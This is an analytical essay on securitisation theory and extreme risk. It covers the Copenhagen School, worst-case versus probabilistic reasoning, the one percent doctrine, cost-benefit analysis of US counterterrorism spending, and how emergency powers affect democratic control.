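# Securitisation of extreme risks and its effect on democratic politics

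## The basic terms: security, extreme risk and democratic politics

In international relations, securitisation is the process by which someone presents an issue as a threat to survival and others accept that account, so that measures outside the ordinary political rules seem justified. Before November 2015, France dealt with jihadist violence mainly through police work, criminal trials and laws that parliament debated. After attackers killed 130 people in Paris on 13 November, President François Hollande declared that France was at war with an army of jihadists and ordered immediate border controls and a state of emergency. Over the following months he stepped up air strikes in Syria, while the security forces gained disputed new powers at home. Eroukhmanoff (2018), in *Securitisation Theory*, counts this as a successful securitisation, and adds that theorists who call it one do not doubt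 that the Islamic State group existed or that it organised attacks in Europe. The term describes a change in how a state treats a problem, without judging whether the problem deserves that treatment.

In Paris the attack had already happened. Governments also invoke survival against dangers that may never happen but would be catastrophic if they did, such as nuclear war or the loss of human control over an artificial intelligence. Citizens then have to decide how much power to hand over based only on a claim about the future.

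### The parts of a securitisation

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave securitisation theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Buzan and Wæver belonged to the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, and their approach is called the Copenhagen School. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the five parts of the definition with quotations from the book.

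| Part | Meaning | France, November 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Securitising actor | The person or body that declares something's survival to be in danger | President Hollande |
| Referent object | The thing that, on the actor's account, needs protection | France, as a state and as "a country of liberty" |
| Existential threat | The danger to the referent object's survival | The Islamic State group |
| Audience | Those whose acceptance the actor needs | The French public and parliament |
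| Exceptional measures | Actions that ordinary rules would forbid or delay | The state of emergency and border controls |

The attempt alone is a securitising move. It becomes securitisation only if the relevant audience accepts both the threat and the need for the measures. A prime minister who warns of mortal danger and then loses the vote has made only a securitising move.

The actor usually holds an office that gives the claim weight. Journalists, academics and think tanks can shape how people see a danger, but Eroukhmanoff classes them as "functional actors" because they cannot move an issue out of ordinary politics. The referent object may be the state, but it may also be an industry, a religious or national identity, a form of government, a local ecosystem or the planet's climate. The last row of the table distinguishes securitisation from mere alarm. In a passage that Critical Legal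 Thinking quotes from the 1998 book, the state claims "a right to use whatever means are necessary" against the danger. In practice, that has meant rule by decree, detention without trial, secrecy and military force.

### From non-politicised to securitised

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place public issues on a range from non-politicised through politicised to securitised. An issue is non-politicised when the state leaves it alone and the public does not argue about it. An issue is politicised when it is part of public policy, so that governments make decisions and spend money on it within normal procedures, and opponents contest what they do. An issue is securitised when it is treated as an existential threat, and officials may handle it outside those procedures. Issues can move in either direction, and desecuritisation is the return from emergency treatment to ordinary politics.

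An issue's place on the range does not correspond to the number of people it kills. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorism, as Critical Legal Thinking points out. Societies tolerate these deaths, yet since September 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify large-scale surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and a series of wars.

Security language alone also does not make an issue securitised. E-IR's *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* discusses the Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986, which penalised American businesses that deliberately hired undocumented migrants. President Ronald Reagan defended the act with security arguments, and the article treats this as the point at which migration went from politicised to securitised. That reading is doubtful under the 1998 definition. Reagan may have made a securitising move, but Congress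 debated and passed the act in the usual way, and fining an employer is an ordinary legal sanction.

Some scholars doubt that the line between normal and exceptional is sharp enough to rely on this heavily. Gad and Petersen (2011), in *Concepts of politics in securitization studies*, reviewed 83 journal articles from 1996 to 2009 and found a strand of critics who argue that the talk and habits of state elites gradually erase the distinction, and that bureaucracies create security policy through daily routine, with no dramatic announcement. If they are right, anyone who looks only for declared emergencies will miss much of security policy, which is a reason to examine each measure individually, whatever a government calls it.

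### Where the idea came from

Gad and Petersen trace the theory to texts from 1989 and 1995 in which Wæver joined a dispute about what "security" should cover. Strategists had long used the word for the defence of the state, chiefly against other states' armies. During the 1980s, reformers wanted to add poverty, human rights and the environment. The peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, for example, built a concept of security on four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver objected that a concept this wide becomes another name for everything politically desirable. He also thought the reformers had asked which problems deserved the label without asking what happens to a problem once it is labelled.

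Wæver's own answer drew on the philosophy of language. J. L. Austin had observed that people sometimes perform an act by speaking. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, is getting married, not describing a marriage. Wæver argued that "security" is a speech act of this kind. When a representative of the state calls something a security problem, the state claims a special right to use any means to block it, and the state and its elites ultimately decide how far that right extends.

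Wæver's clearest example was communist Eastern Europe. The regimes tied "order" to their own survival and regarded almost any social contact with the West as potentially destabilising, which gave them a pretext for acting against anyone who overstepped the permitted limits. Wæver summed up the aim of Western supporters of détente, the policy of easing East-West tension, as "less security, more politics". They tried to remove the pretext by offering the regimes stability, hoping that rulers who felt less threatened would allow more questions to be handled through ordinary politics.

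The slogan rests on an unusual view of security. For Wæver, a country is insecure when it has a security problem and no response, and secure when it has a security problem and some response. The problem dominates in both cases, so he prefers a condition in which nobody has cause to think about the matter in terms of security at all. Most people, by contrast, treat security and insecurity as opposites and want as much security as possible.

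In the 1995 chapter, something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one. The 1998 book also requires an audience to accept the declaration, a difference that matters for democracy. Some critics have read the whole theory as an account of a sovereign imposing its will, which Gad and Petersen call a caricature. Eroukhmanoff reports that Wæver made success depend on the audience to protect politics from the disproportionate power of the state. That protection works only if the audience hears the claim, and a government that acts in secret may present it only to a handful of officials.

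### Sovereign security, extreme risk and existential risk

Sovereign security means security understood as the survival of the state, with the government deciding what threatens the state and what may be done about it. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes already argued, in a passage that Wæver quotes, that whoever has the task of keeping the peace must also have the right to choose the means and to judge what endangers it. Hobbes extended this right to action "before hand", to prevent discord at home and hostility from abroad, and this is the part of his argument that matters most for dangers that have not yet appeared.

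An extreme risk is a possible catastrophe that people judge unlikely or whose likelihood nobody knows. The category partly overlaps with existential risk. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, take the standard definition of existential risk from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who limits the term to risks of extinction for intelligent life originating on Earth, or of permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. A terrorist nuclear attack on a single city would be an extreme risk but not an existential one. Bostrom's definition does not depend on likelihood, so someone who thinks human extinction is probable this century can still call it an existential risk.

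Hobson and Corry object to using "risk" and "threat" as synonyms. A threat is imminent, and a direct causal chain links its source to the harm. A risk may be distant and uncertain, and it concerns the conditions under which harm could come about later. The difference affects how much a government can justify. If an army is on the border, the government has one thing to repel, and the emergency can end when the army withdraws. A government that tries to control every condition under which a catastrophe might become possible has far more to control and no obvious point at which to stop. Hobson and Corry warn that bringing risks into security politics may help a society prepare for distant dangers, but may also lead to deeper and wider securitisation than anyone wanted at the start. The pressure to securitise is greater where officials rely on possibilistic reasoning, deciding by what could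 happen and giving little or no weight to how likely it is.

### Three meanings of "existential threat"

Politicians and scholars apply the phrase "existential threat" to states, to ways of life and to the human species. An argument that works for one of these may fail for another.

A threat to a state endangers its existence as a self-governing unit. Wæver's proposed test is whether the challenge determines if the state is to be or not to be. If it does, it comes before everything else, because a state that has ceased to exist cannot settle any other question. The test is hard to apply. *Existential Threat as a Casus Belli* (2023) argues that nobody can speak unambiguously of a state's death, and that an existential threat to a state should therefore not count as a reason to go to war. A state can lose a province, a constitution or a ruling party and carry on under the same name. Rulers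 also have an interest in confusing the state's survival with their own, as the Eastern European regimes did.

A threat to a way of life endangers a society's values or identity. Hollande said that the jihadists had attacked France because it was a country of liberty. Three weeks later the British prime minister, David Cameron, told the House of Commons that they attack "because of who we are". Neither country faced conquest. Damage to a way of life comes in degrees, and no one can say exactly when it has been destroyed, so a speaker can apply the claim to a wide range of threats. Measures meant to protect a way of life may also damage it, as when a country defends its liberty by locking people up without trial.

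A threat to the species is the meaning closest to existential risk. *Existential Security* (Sears 2020) uses it for human-made dangers that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to extinction. Extinction at least has a clear meaning, but it has never happened to humanity, so we can't estimate its frequency from past cases as we can for road deaths or terrorist attacks. The case for taking it seriously has to rest on models and argument. Any response would still depend largely on states, since they have the armies, the police and most of the money. A government may therefore invoke humanity's survival when asking for powers that mainly serve the government's own survival.

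### Five tests of democratic control

Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues (2021) remark in *Emergency Politics After Globalization* that governments have often bent constitutional rules in the name of an urgent threat. Judging how far a government has done so in a particular case requires a standard. The five tests below are this report's own and are not part of securitisation theory.

1. **Public:** citizens can find out that the measure exists and what it allows.
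2. **Open to dissent:** people can criticise it and campaign against it without punishment.
3. **Authorised by a legislature:** elected representatives have voted for it, and the executive has not simply ordered it.
4. **Reviewable by a court:** an independent judge can examine it and stop it.
5. **Limited in time:** it lapses on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it.

A measure can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a parliament could pass a law that lets the police hold terrorism suspects for months without charge. If the debate is open, the opposition votes against the law, and detainees can appeal to a judge, the law passes the first four tests, but it fails the last if it has no expiry date. A legislature could also approve a two-year surveillance programme in closed session. The programme would have legislative authority and an end date, but because it is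 secret, citizens could not object to it and the people under surveillance would not know to go to court.

Real cases are mixed in the same way. When Cameron asked the Commons on 2 December 2015 to support air strikes in Syria, he made his case in public, opponents answered him and the legislature voted. This does not establish whether a court could review the strikes or when they had to end. The secretive drone strikes that Eroukhmanoff lists among War on Terror measures fail the first test, which is public argument.

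A score out of five would mislead, because secrecy undermines the other tests as well. A government under attack may have to act before parliament can meet, and a vote within days is much closer to a pass than no vote at all. A measure can also pass all five tests and still be unwise, since a legislature can vote openly for a cruel or useless law.

### The claim to be examined

The thesis is that when governments treat an extreme risk as a matter of sovereign security and reason from the worst case, they tend to remove decisions from democratic control. Their measures fail more of the five tests than ordinary policy on the same subject would. The measures also last, because nobody can prove that the worst case has become impossible.

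The thesis would fail if leaders often described a danger in the language of survival while policy still went through normal legislation. It would also fail if legislatures often authorised emergency powers, courts checked them, and governments gave them up on time. It would be much weaker if something other than the claim of threat explained the loss of control. For example, a nuclear missile can arrive within half an hour, and that alone might leave the decision to very few people, whatever politicians said about survival.

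Securitising a risk could be justified even if it weakens democratic control. Wæver prefers desecuritisation, but Critical Legal Thinking reports that some critics think the climate crisis is so dire that it ought to be securitised to mobilise resources for a response. Whether emergency treatment is justified depends largely on whether it makes the catastrophe less likely.

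## Acting on the possible instead of the probable

To judge an emergency measure, a government needs to know how much less likely it makes the catastrophe, and whether that reduction is worth the price. Regulators of nuclear reactors, aviation and pollution routinely answer with cost-benefit analysis. A measure is worth its cost C if the fall in probability that it brings about, Δp, multiplied by the loss L that the catastrophe would cause, is greater than C:

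Δp × L > C

Suppose a country faces a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. Removing that risk is worth up to $10 billion, and halving it up to $5 billion. An analyst who puts money values on lives, time and privacy can include deaths in the cost of the disaster, and lost time or privacy in the cost of preventing it. If officials treat the same disaster as certain, they can justify spending up to $1 trillion to prevent it, a hundred times as much, without having learned anything new about the danger.

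### What changes when likelihood drops out

Possibilistic reasoning gives little or no weight to likelihood, and it changes more than the size of the budget. The table compares it with probabilistic reasoning for a possible loss of $1 trillion.

| Chance of the loss | Value of removing it, ordinary rule | Value of removing it, treated as certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
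| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $1 trillion |
| 1 in a million | $1 million | $1 trillion |

The last column is constant, so evidence about likelihood no longer affects the decision. If an intelligence service finds good reason to lower its estimate from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million, the justified spending falls by a factor of 100,000 under the ordinary rule, but an official who treats the danger as certain would spend as much as before.

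Officials who treat any chance of a disaster as a certainty rank risks only by the size of the possible loss. They put a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2 trillion ahead of a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 trillion, although the expected losses are $2 million and $100 billion respectively. They also find it hard to stop adding measures, because reducing the chance from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent leaves them with as much reason to act as before.

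The US Department of Homeland Security once used a scoring system that came close to ranking targets by what was possible instead of what was probable (Mueller and Stewart 2011, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*). To decide which targets to protect, officials gave each one up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, then added up to 20 points for the likelihood of an attack. A vital and vulnerable site that nobody would ever attack could score 80, while a modest site that terrorists were certain to attack might score 50. If the department had multiplied the scores, as standard risk assessment requires, the first site would have scored zero.

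### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind attributes the best-known statement of possibilistic reasoning to Dick Cheney, vice president under George W. Bush. Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) describes a briefing about a meeting in Kandahar between Osama bin Laden, his deputy and a radical Pakistani nuclear scientist. According to Time, Cheney said that America needed a new way to deal with a "low-probability, high-impact event". If there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, he concluded, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". In a PBS interview, also titled *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind dates the briefing to two months after the attacks of September 2001, when the government feared a second wave.

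Suskind argues in The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* that the doctrine separated analysis from action, made suspicion alone enough reason to act, and guided American policy for years. The evidence for the doctrine's exact wording is weaker than the fame of those words suggests. The Christian Science Monitor's review, *Has life in America gotten any safer since 9/11?*, criticises the book for having too many re-created conversations.

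The 1 per cent in the remark is the chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda, which is higher than the chance of an explosion. Even with their help, al-Qaeda would have had to obtain the material, build a working device and get it into a city. If, for illustration, it had a one-in-ten chance of doing all that, the chance of an attack would have been one in a thousand. Mueller and Stewart put the losses from a nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal in New York at up to $5 trillion, so removing the danger would have been worth up to about $5 billion.

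That sum would pay for a very thorough investigation. A government following the ordinary rule would also have sent its best officers to Pakistan that week. The doctrine matters only when the response costs much more, as a war does. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost the United States $150 billion in 2009 alone, by Mueller and Stewart's figures.

People who defend strong action against nuclear terrorism sometimes mix the two ways of reasoning. In *A Response to the Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, the political scientist Graham Allison (2009) replies to writers who consider a terrorist bomb almost impossible. He cites the ordinary rule that risk equals likelihood times consequences. He also recalls that Cold War policymakers judged nuclear war unlikely and still felt bound to do everything feasible to prevent it. Under the ordinary rule, however, some feasible measures cost too much for the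 small reduction in risk they bring.

### Furedi on terrorism and the millennium bug

In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), the sociologist Frank Furedi argued that this kind of reasoning had spread far beyond the Bush administration, and he blamed a loss of confidence in knowledge. People once expected science to turn uncertainty into calculable risks, but Furedi found that sociologists such as Ulrich Beck and Niklas Luhmann now described the future as unknowable, which left little for further research to do. People who accept this view ask what could possibly go wrong instead of how likely a harm is, and Furedi said the answer to that question is always "everything".

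Furedi's main case is terrorism. In February 2002 a reporter asked the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, whether he had evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Furedi compares this with a 2006 paper in which Greenpeace raised the same objection to risk assessments of environmental damage. He concludes that environmentalists and advocates of pre-emptive war, who agreed on little else, had both found a reason to act without proof.

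The slogan is only half right, because how far it holds depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose investigators think it equally likely that a country has hidden weapons or has none, and that a search would find any weapons four times out of five. If they search and find nothing, the chance that the weapons exist falls from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. The failed search is evidence, though not proof, that there are no weapons. The estimate would stay at 50 per cent only if the search had no chance of finding them.

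Furedi connects this way of thinking with political power, citing the scholars Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster, who argue that precaution favours "a politics of speed based on the sovereign decision of dangerousness". If evidence cannot settle whether a danger is real, someone in authority has to decide, and the worst case gives that person a reason to decide quickly. Possibilistic reasoning feeds into securitisation through the temptation to imagine threats so extreme that "ordinary moral norms and laws do not apply", as the terrorism scholar Jessica Stern, whom Furedi quotes, puts it.

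Furedi's other case is the millennium bug. Experts warned in the late 1990s that computer programs would behave in 2000 as if the year were 1900. The Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni thought this could cause famine in the United States. Douglass Carmichael, a consultant to the Pentagon, would not rule out a social collapse like those in Rwanda and Bosnia. Gartner, a firm that advises businesses on technology, predicted that 30 per cent of companies worldwide would suffer a critical software failure. Furedi says that the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, and that the main effect of precaution was to make a technical fault seem like an apocalypse.

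This case is weaker than Furedi suggests. If little went wrong on 1 January 2000, that could be because the danger was small or because engineers repaired the software in time. A fair test would compare firms or countries that made extensive repairs with those that made few, and Furedi offers no such comparison. The bug is also a poor example of an unknowable danger, because engineers knew its cause and date and could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward.

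The case shows, however, that worst-case reasoning does not always lead to emergency rule. Furedi reports enormous spending and lurid predictions, but no detention without trial or rule by decree. Governments that imagine the worst may respond only by spending money, especially when no enemy is behind the danger.

Furedi's wider claim about Western culture is hard to test. He gives striking quotations, but he does not measure how often officials reasoned this way or whether they did so less often in the past. He also concedes that risk assessment is still important in policy. Tony Blair, for instance, relied on expert assessments of terrorism while insisting that nobody could fully know the risk. Furedi believes that when the two approaches conflict, the worst case usually wins. American security spending provides firmer evidence on that point.

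### Clarke's defence of worst-case thinking

Lee Clarke, an American sociologist who studies disasters, thinks that people do too little worst-case thinking. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) describes the usual view that worrying about unlikely events such as air crashes is irrational. He responds in *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, from University of Chicago Press, that air passengers know that a crash is very unlikely, which is why they board, but also know what happens if the aircraft gets into serious trouble at 30,000 feet. He thinks it is reasonable to worry about both.

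In *Worst Cases* Clarke sharply contrasts possibilistic and probabilistic thinking, but he wants the first to complement the second, and he proposes conceptual tools to discipline it. His article *Possibilistic thinking* (2008) recommends attention to consequences "while not ignoring their likelihood of occurrence". His reason is that large disasters are too rare to provide a meaningful distribution of events, so an analyst cannot estimate their frequency from past records as an insurer can for car accidents. Because he still takes likelihood into account, he is not defending the one percent doctrine, which removes it from the response altogether.

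Clarke's example of life insurance shows the difference. People buy a policy even though they will probably not die this year, and others call them irresponsible if they go without one. But the price of the policy depends on probability. If someone has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying this year, a policy that pays $500,000 has an expected payout of $500. A cautious parent may happily pay $700, but nobody would pay $500,000, which would be the price if death this year were certain.

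Clarke's discussion of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, supports planning for disaster, but not ignoring how likely it is. He calls the disaster "predictable and predicted". Engineers already knew how to keep the water out, and researchers could estimate how many residents would stay. Officials failed to act on good estimates, so they needed to take probability more seriously as well as consequences. Yet Clarke had also expected worse, because in the worst-case scenarios the Mississippi spilled into the city, which did not happen. He remarks that "worst cases can always be worse", which makes planning for them difficult, since somebody has to decide where to stop imagining. Christianity Today's review of the book makes a related complaint, that Clarke's use of the term "worst case" is "fuzzy".

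Clarke's most useful argument is that resources should move to the places where people live and work, because command and control of disasters has never worked. After a plane crash or an office fire, the first person to help is usually the one in the next seat or cubicle. In a severe epidemic, undertakers become part of a country's critical infrastructure. He adds that panic is rare and that officials invoke it to hoard information and resources. Worst-case thinking does not in itself require secrecy or a stronger executive. A government could take the worst case seriously and respond by informing the public and spreading power more widely.

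### How many attacks would justify the spending?

Mueller and Stewart applied the ordinary rule to the money that the United States added to domestic security after September 2001. Nobody knows how many attacks that money prevented. They therefore ran the calculation backwards and asked how many attacks there would have to be, without the added spending, for it to break even:

attacks per year = annual cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk that the spending removes)

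By 2009 federal, state and local governments were spending about $75 billion a year more than before, including on intelligence. Mueller and Stewart assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public removed half of the risk, and that the extra spending removed another 45 per cent. They took $100 million as a high estimate of the loss from a small successful attack, like the car bombing attempted in Times Square in 2010. Dividing $75 billion by $100 million × 0.45 gives 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day.

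In a later version, *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) assumed that such a bomb would cause a loss of $500 million. They had the example of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, after which the search for the attackers and business closures did more economic damage than the explosions. They also assumed that the new money removed half of the risk. The table applies their formula to the whole $75 billion and to the FBI's counterterrorism budget of about $3 billion, which they generously credited with removing 90 per cent of the risk.

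| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed to justify $75 billion | Attacks needed to justify the FBI's $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing | $500 million | 300 a year | 6 or 7 a year |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 2 every 3 years |
| September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 60 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 1,500 years |

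Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or committed violence in the United States after September 2001. These terrorists killed 19 Americans over twelve years. Some dreamed of toppling buildings, while others planned smaller attacks, such as a grenade in a shopping-centre rubbish bin. On this record, the whole $75 billion looks very hard to justify, though the FBI's share might be justified. Mueller and Stewart also think hardened cockpit doors are worth their cost, so their method does not lead them to reject security measures in general.

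Critics have objected that terrorism differs from accidents because terrorists plan. Clark Kent Ervin of the Aspen Institute made a version of this objection to Mueller's earlier work in Cato Unbound's *The Case for Doing Nothing* (2006). He stressed al-Qaeda's repeated intention to strike again and mocked the comparison with accidents as an "argumentum ad statisticum". The objection has some force, because good defences might explain a quiet decade. The break-even method partly answers it by counting the attacks that would have happened without those defences, but analysts still have to guess that number. Mueller and Stewart infer from indirect evidence that it is low. They note that few plots emerged in the months after September 2001, before the new measures were working, and that a determined terrorist who found one target guarded could easily choose another.

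Mueller and Stewart also doubt that the government has foiled many large plots in secret. Dana Priest, a reporter at the Washington Post, often heard officials make that claim. She asked them for examples that the newspaper could print, even in general terms, and received none. Mueller and Stewart answer the suggestion that the police catch only incompetent terrorists by saying that competent ones have had more than a decade to strike.

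Changing the assumptions does not easily justify the total spending. A study for the Department of Homeland Security proposed valuing a death from terrorism at twice the usual figure. Even if that doubled the entire loss from each attack, there would still have to be 150 Boston-type attacks a year for the spending to break even. Assuming instead that the new money removed all of the risk would also halve the number to 150.

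In the nuclear row, however, the full $75 billion breaks even if terrorists would otherwise destroy central Manhattan once every 33 years. Mueller and Stewart answer that anyone who believes this should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism, not on general protection. This is a good reply for most of the budget, but it leaves open how much to spend on the nuclear danger.

The department did little to settle such questions. Mueller and Stewart searched its documents and found only one published figure for how much any measure reduced risk. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked for a full cost-benefit study of scanning every US-bound shipping container. The department agreed that the study would better inform Congress but declined to do it, citing the burden on its resources. Legislators approved this spending, and much of it was public,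 but they had no estimate of likelihood to debate.

### When the loss is astronomical

The ordinary rule restrains spending only if the possible loss is limited. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom applies expected-value reasoning to human extinction and reaches conclusions as demanding as Cheney's. He supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, that makes at least 10^16 future lives.

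Bostrom then considers a reduction in the risk of extinction of one millionth of one percentage point. As a probability, that is 10^-8, or one in a hundred million. Multiplying it by the number of lives gives:

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8

The tiny reduction is worth 100 million lives in expectation. American agencies often value a life at $6 million to $7 million, according to Mueller and Stewart. At $7 million each, 100 million lives are worth $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. The calculation still includes likelihood, but a low likelihood no longer rules anything out, because almost any sacrifice today would be small beside the gain.

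Many people reject the argument's moral premise that preventing the existence of future people is a loss comparable to killing people alive now. Someone who cares only about those alive today would count about 8 billion lives instead of 10^16, and the same reduction would save 80 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the reduction would be worth $560 million, a normal sum for a public programme.

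Even if the premise is right, nobody can measure a change of one in a hundred million in the chance of extinction. An analyst who claims that a policy causes such a change relies on a chain of guesses, which may be wrong about the direction of the change as well as its size. If a policy raised the risk by the same amount, the expected loss would be 100 million lives. Such large stakes make every side effect important too, and they are no reason for a government to prefer a drastic policy unless it has grounds to think that the policy helps more than it harms. Bostrom treats reducing existential risk as a rule of thumb for people who want to do good, and accepts that other moral aims exist.

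### The worst case of the remedy

The same problem arises with smaller dangers. A government that imagines the worst outcome of doing nothing but only the intended outcome of its own measure will always favour the measure. Bruce Schneier, a security analyst whom Mueller and Stewart quote, gives the example of a nuclear power station. Worst-case reasoning rules out building it, because the reactor could melt down, but also rules out not building it, because power could run short and society could collapse.

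The precautionary principle holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction against serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's central objection, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), is that a strong version of the rule paralyses anyone who applies it consistently, because regulation, inaction and every option in between carry risks of their own. People who think the principle gives clear guidance have usually noticed only some of those risks.

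Longer queues at airport security led some Americans to make short journeys by car, which is far more dangerous than flying. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that this caused 500 or more additional road deaths a year. By their count, Islamist extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide, outside war zones, in the years after September 2001. Screening may still have saved lives by preventing attacks, but a fair account has to weigh those lives against the additional road deaths.

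The ordinary rule can include this danger. Let q be the probability that the remedy itself causes a catastrophe, and let M be the loss from that catastrophe. The measure is then worth taking if:

Δp × L > C + q × M

If a military operation could remove the 1 per cent risk of losing $1 trillion discussed above for $4 billion, it would seem worthwhile, because removing the risk is worth $10 billion. But if the operation also had a 0.8 per cent chance of provoking a different disaster of the same size, its expected cost would rise by $8 billion to $12 billion, and it would no longer be worth it. An official who treats any chance as a certainty cannot make this comparison, because that official would count both disasters as certain.

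For emergency powers, M includes the chance that a government keeps them, turns them on its opponents or uses them to hide its mistakes. These harms are hard to put a dollar value on. Mueller and Stewart acknowledge that lost privacy is a cost but leave it out of their $75 billion. Leaving out a harm for this reason sets its value at zero, which is as arbitrary as treating an unlikely attack as certain.

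### Unknown probabilities and heavy tails

The best argument for worst-case thinking is that the ordinary rule needs numbers that may not exist. In a second paper from 2009, *A Precautionary-Principled Approach Towards Uncertain Risks*, the decision researcher Charles Vlek concludes from decades of criticism that formal risk analysis suits only reasonably well-defined problems. Experts may disagree about both the possible harms of a new technology and their probability. Vlek defends precaution as a rational principle of survival, since a false alarm costs money but a missed danger may cause irreversible harm.

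The problem is worse when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls only slowly as they get larger. Suppose a loss of $1 billion has a 10 per cent chance, $10 billion a 1 per cent chance and $100 billion a 0.1 per cent chance. Each adds $100 million to the expected loss. If the pattern continues, the total grows without limit, and almost all of it comes from disasters nobody has seen. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step instead of tenfold, the contributions would be $100 million, $10 million and $1 million, and the total would settle at about $111 million. Legal Planet's *New Approaches to Analyzing Uncertainty* observes that economic models often simply assume a thin tail, in which extreme harms are very unlikely.

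The economist Martin Weitzman applied this point to global warming in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Scientists have few observations of extreme warming, so they are unsure how much warming a given rise in greenhouse gases would cause and how wide the range of their estimates should be. Weitzman showed that this second uncertainty can produce a heavy tail. When he also assumed that human welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss became infinite. He called the result a dismal theorem because ordinary cost-benefit analysis then produces no finite answer.

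Weitzman recognised that an analyst can restore a finite answer by capping the worst loss, but the answer then depends on where the cap is set. Another economist, William Nordhaus, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about the tail and about people's aversion to risk. The theorem shows that an average based on past experience can leave out the part of the danger that matters most, but not that society should spend everything it has on climate policy.

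That criticism also applies to Mueller and Stewart. By their own account, the attacks of September 2001 killed seven times as many people as any other terrorist attack in history. The attacks cost about $200 billion, equal to the damage from 400 attacks like the one in Boston. Mueller and Stewart tend to treat them as an aberration, but if terrorism has a heavy tail, such attacks account for most of the expected loss, and a dozen quiet years are little evidence of how often they happen. Their break-even table is still useful because it shows how probable an attack would have to be for security spending to break even.

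Sunstein's concept of "probability neglect" explains why officials and voters may go wrong even when good estimates exist. When strong emotions are involved, "people's attention is focused on the bad outcome itself", as Mueller and Stewart quote him, and they demand a large government response even if the risk is small. Politicians have an incentive to provide one, since voters may blame them for an attack but rarely for wasted precautions. But politicians can resist this pressure. After a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon in 1983, Ronald Reagan made some speeches, eventually withdrew the troops and won re-election the next year.

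These positions are closer than they first appear. They differ over how much evidence a government needs before it acts, and how much it may sacrifice when it has very little. Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people count the costs and dangers of the precautions. The version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which Vlek reproduces, is also modest. It says a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. But the 1998 Wingspread statement puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

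Partial knowledge of a risk can narrow disagreement about how much to spend on preventing it. Suppose that experts can say only that the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Removing one year's risk is worth between $100 million and $10 billion. A measure that does so is worth taking if it costs $50 million and not worth taking if it costs $50 billion, whichever experts are right. If it costs $2 billion, the decision depends on which experts one believes and how cautious one wants to be. Legislators can debate that in public if the government publishes its estimate and explains where it came from. If ministers say that likelihood is irrelevant, or keep the estimate secret, legislators can judge the measure only by the description of the worst case.

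## How a claim of threat becomes permission to break the ordinary rules

A government that describes a catastrophe gains new powers only if other people accept the description, or at least fail to stop what it does next. In January 2019 President Donald Trump told a television audience of 40 million that the United States faced a "growing humanitarian and security crisis" on its border with Mexico. He said that people who had entered illegally had killed thousands of Americans, that thousands more would die unless the country acted at once, and that Congress should provide $5.7 billion for a barrier. *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies* (McGillen, 2021) discusses the speech alongside a poll in which 51 per cent of respondents saw an escalating security crisis and 49 per cent saw mainly a manufactured political one. Congress granted only a fraction of the money, and Trump then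 declared a national emergency to obtain more. When both houses passed a resolution to end the emergency, he vetoed it.

By the standard definition, this looks like a failed securitising move, because about half of the public and majorities in both houses rejected it. Exceptional measures still followed, so their use cannot depend only on how many people believe a claim of threat.

### The speaker, the words and the danger

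Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde listed "facilitating conditions" that make a securitising move more likely to succeed but don't guarantee it. *Securitization through the schoolbook?* (Ide, Detges and Leimeister, 2019) summarises three. The first is that the speaker follows a recognisable plot, in which something valuable faces a threat to its existence and only urgent measures can save it. The second is that the speaker has social capital, the standing that makes others listen. The third is that the alleged danger has features that help people believe in it, as a column of tanks near a border does because people know what tanks have done before.

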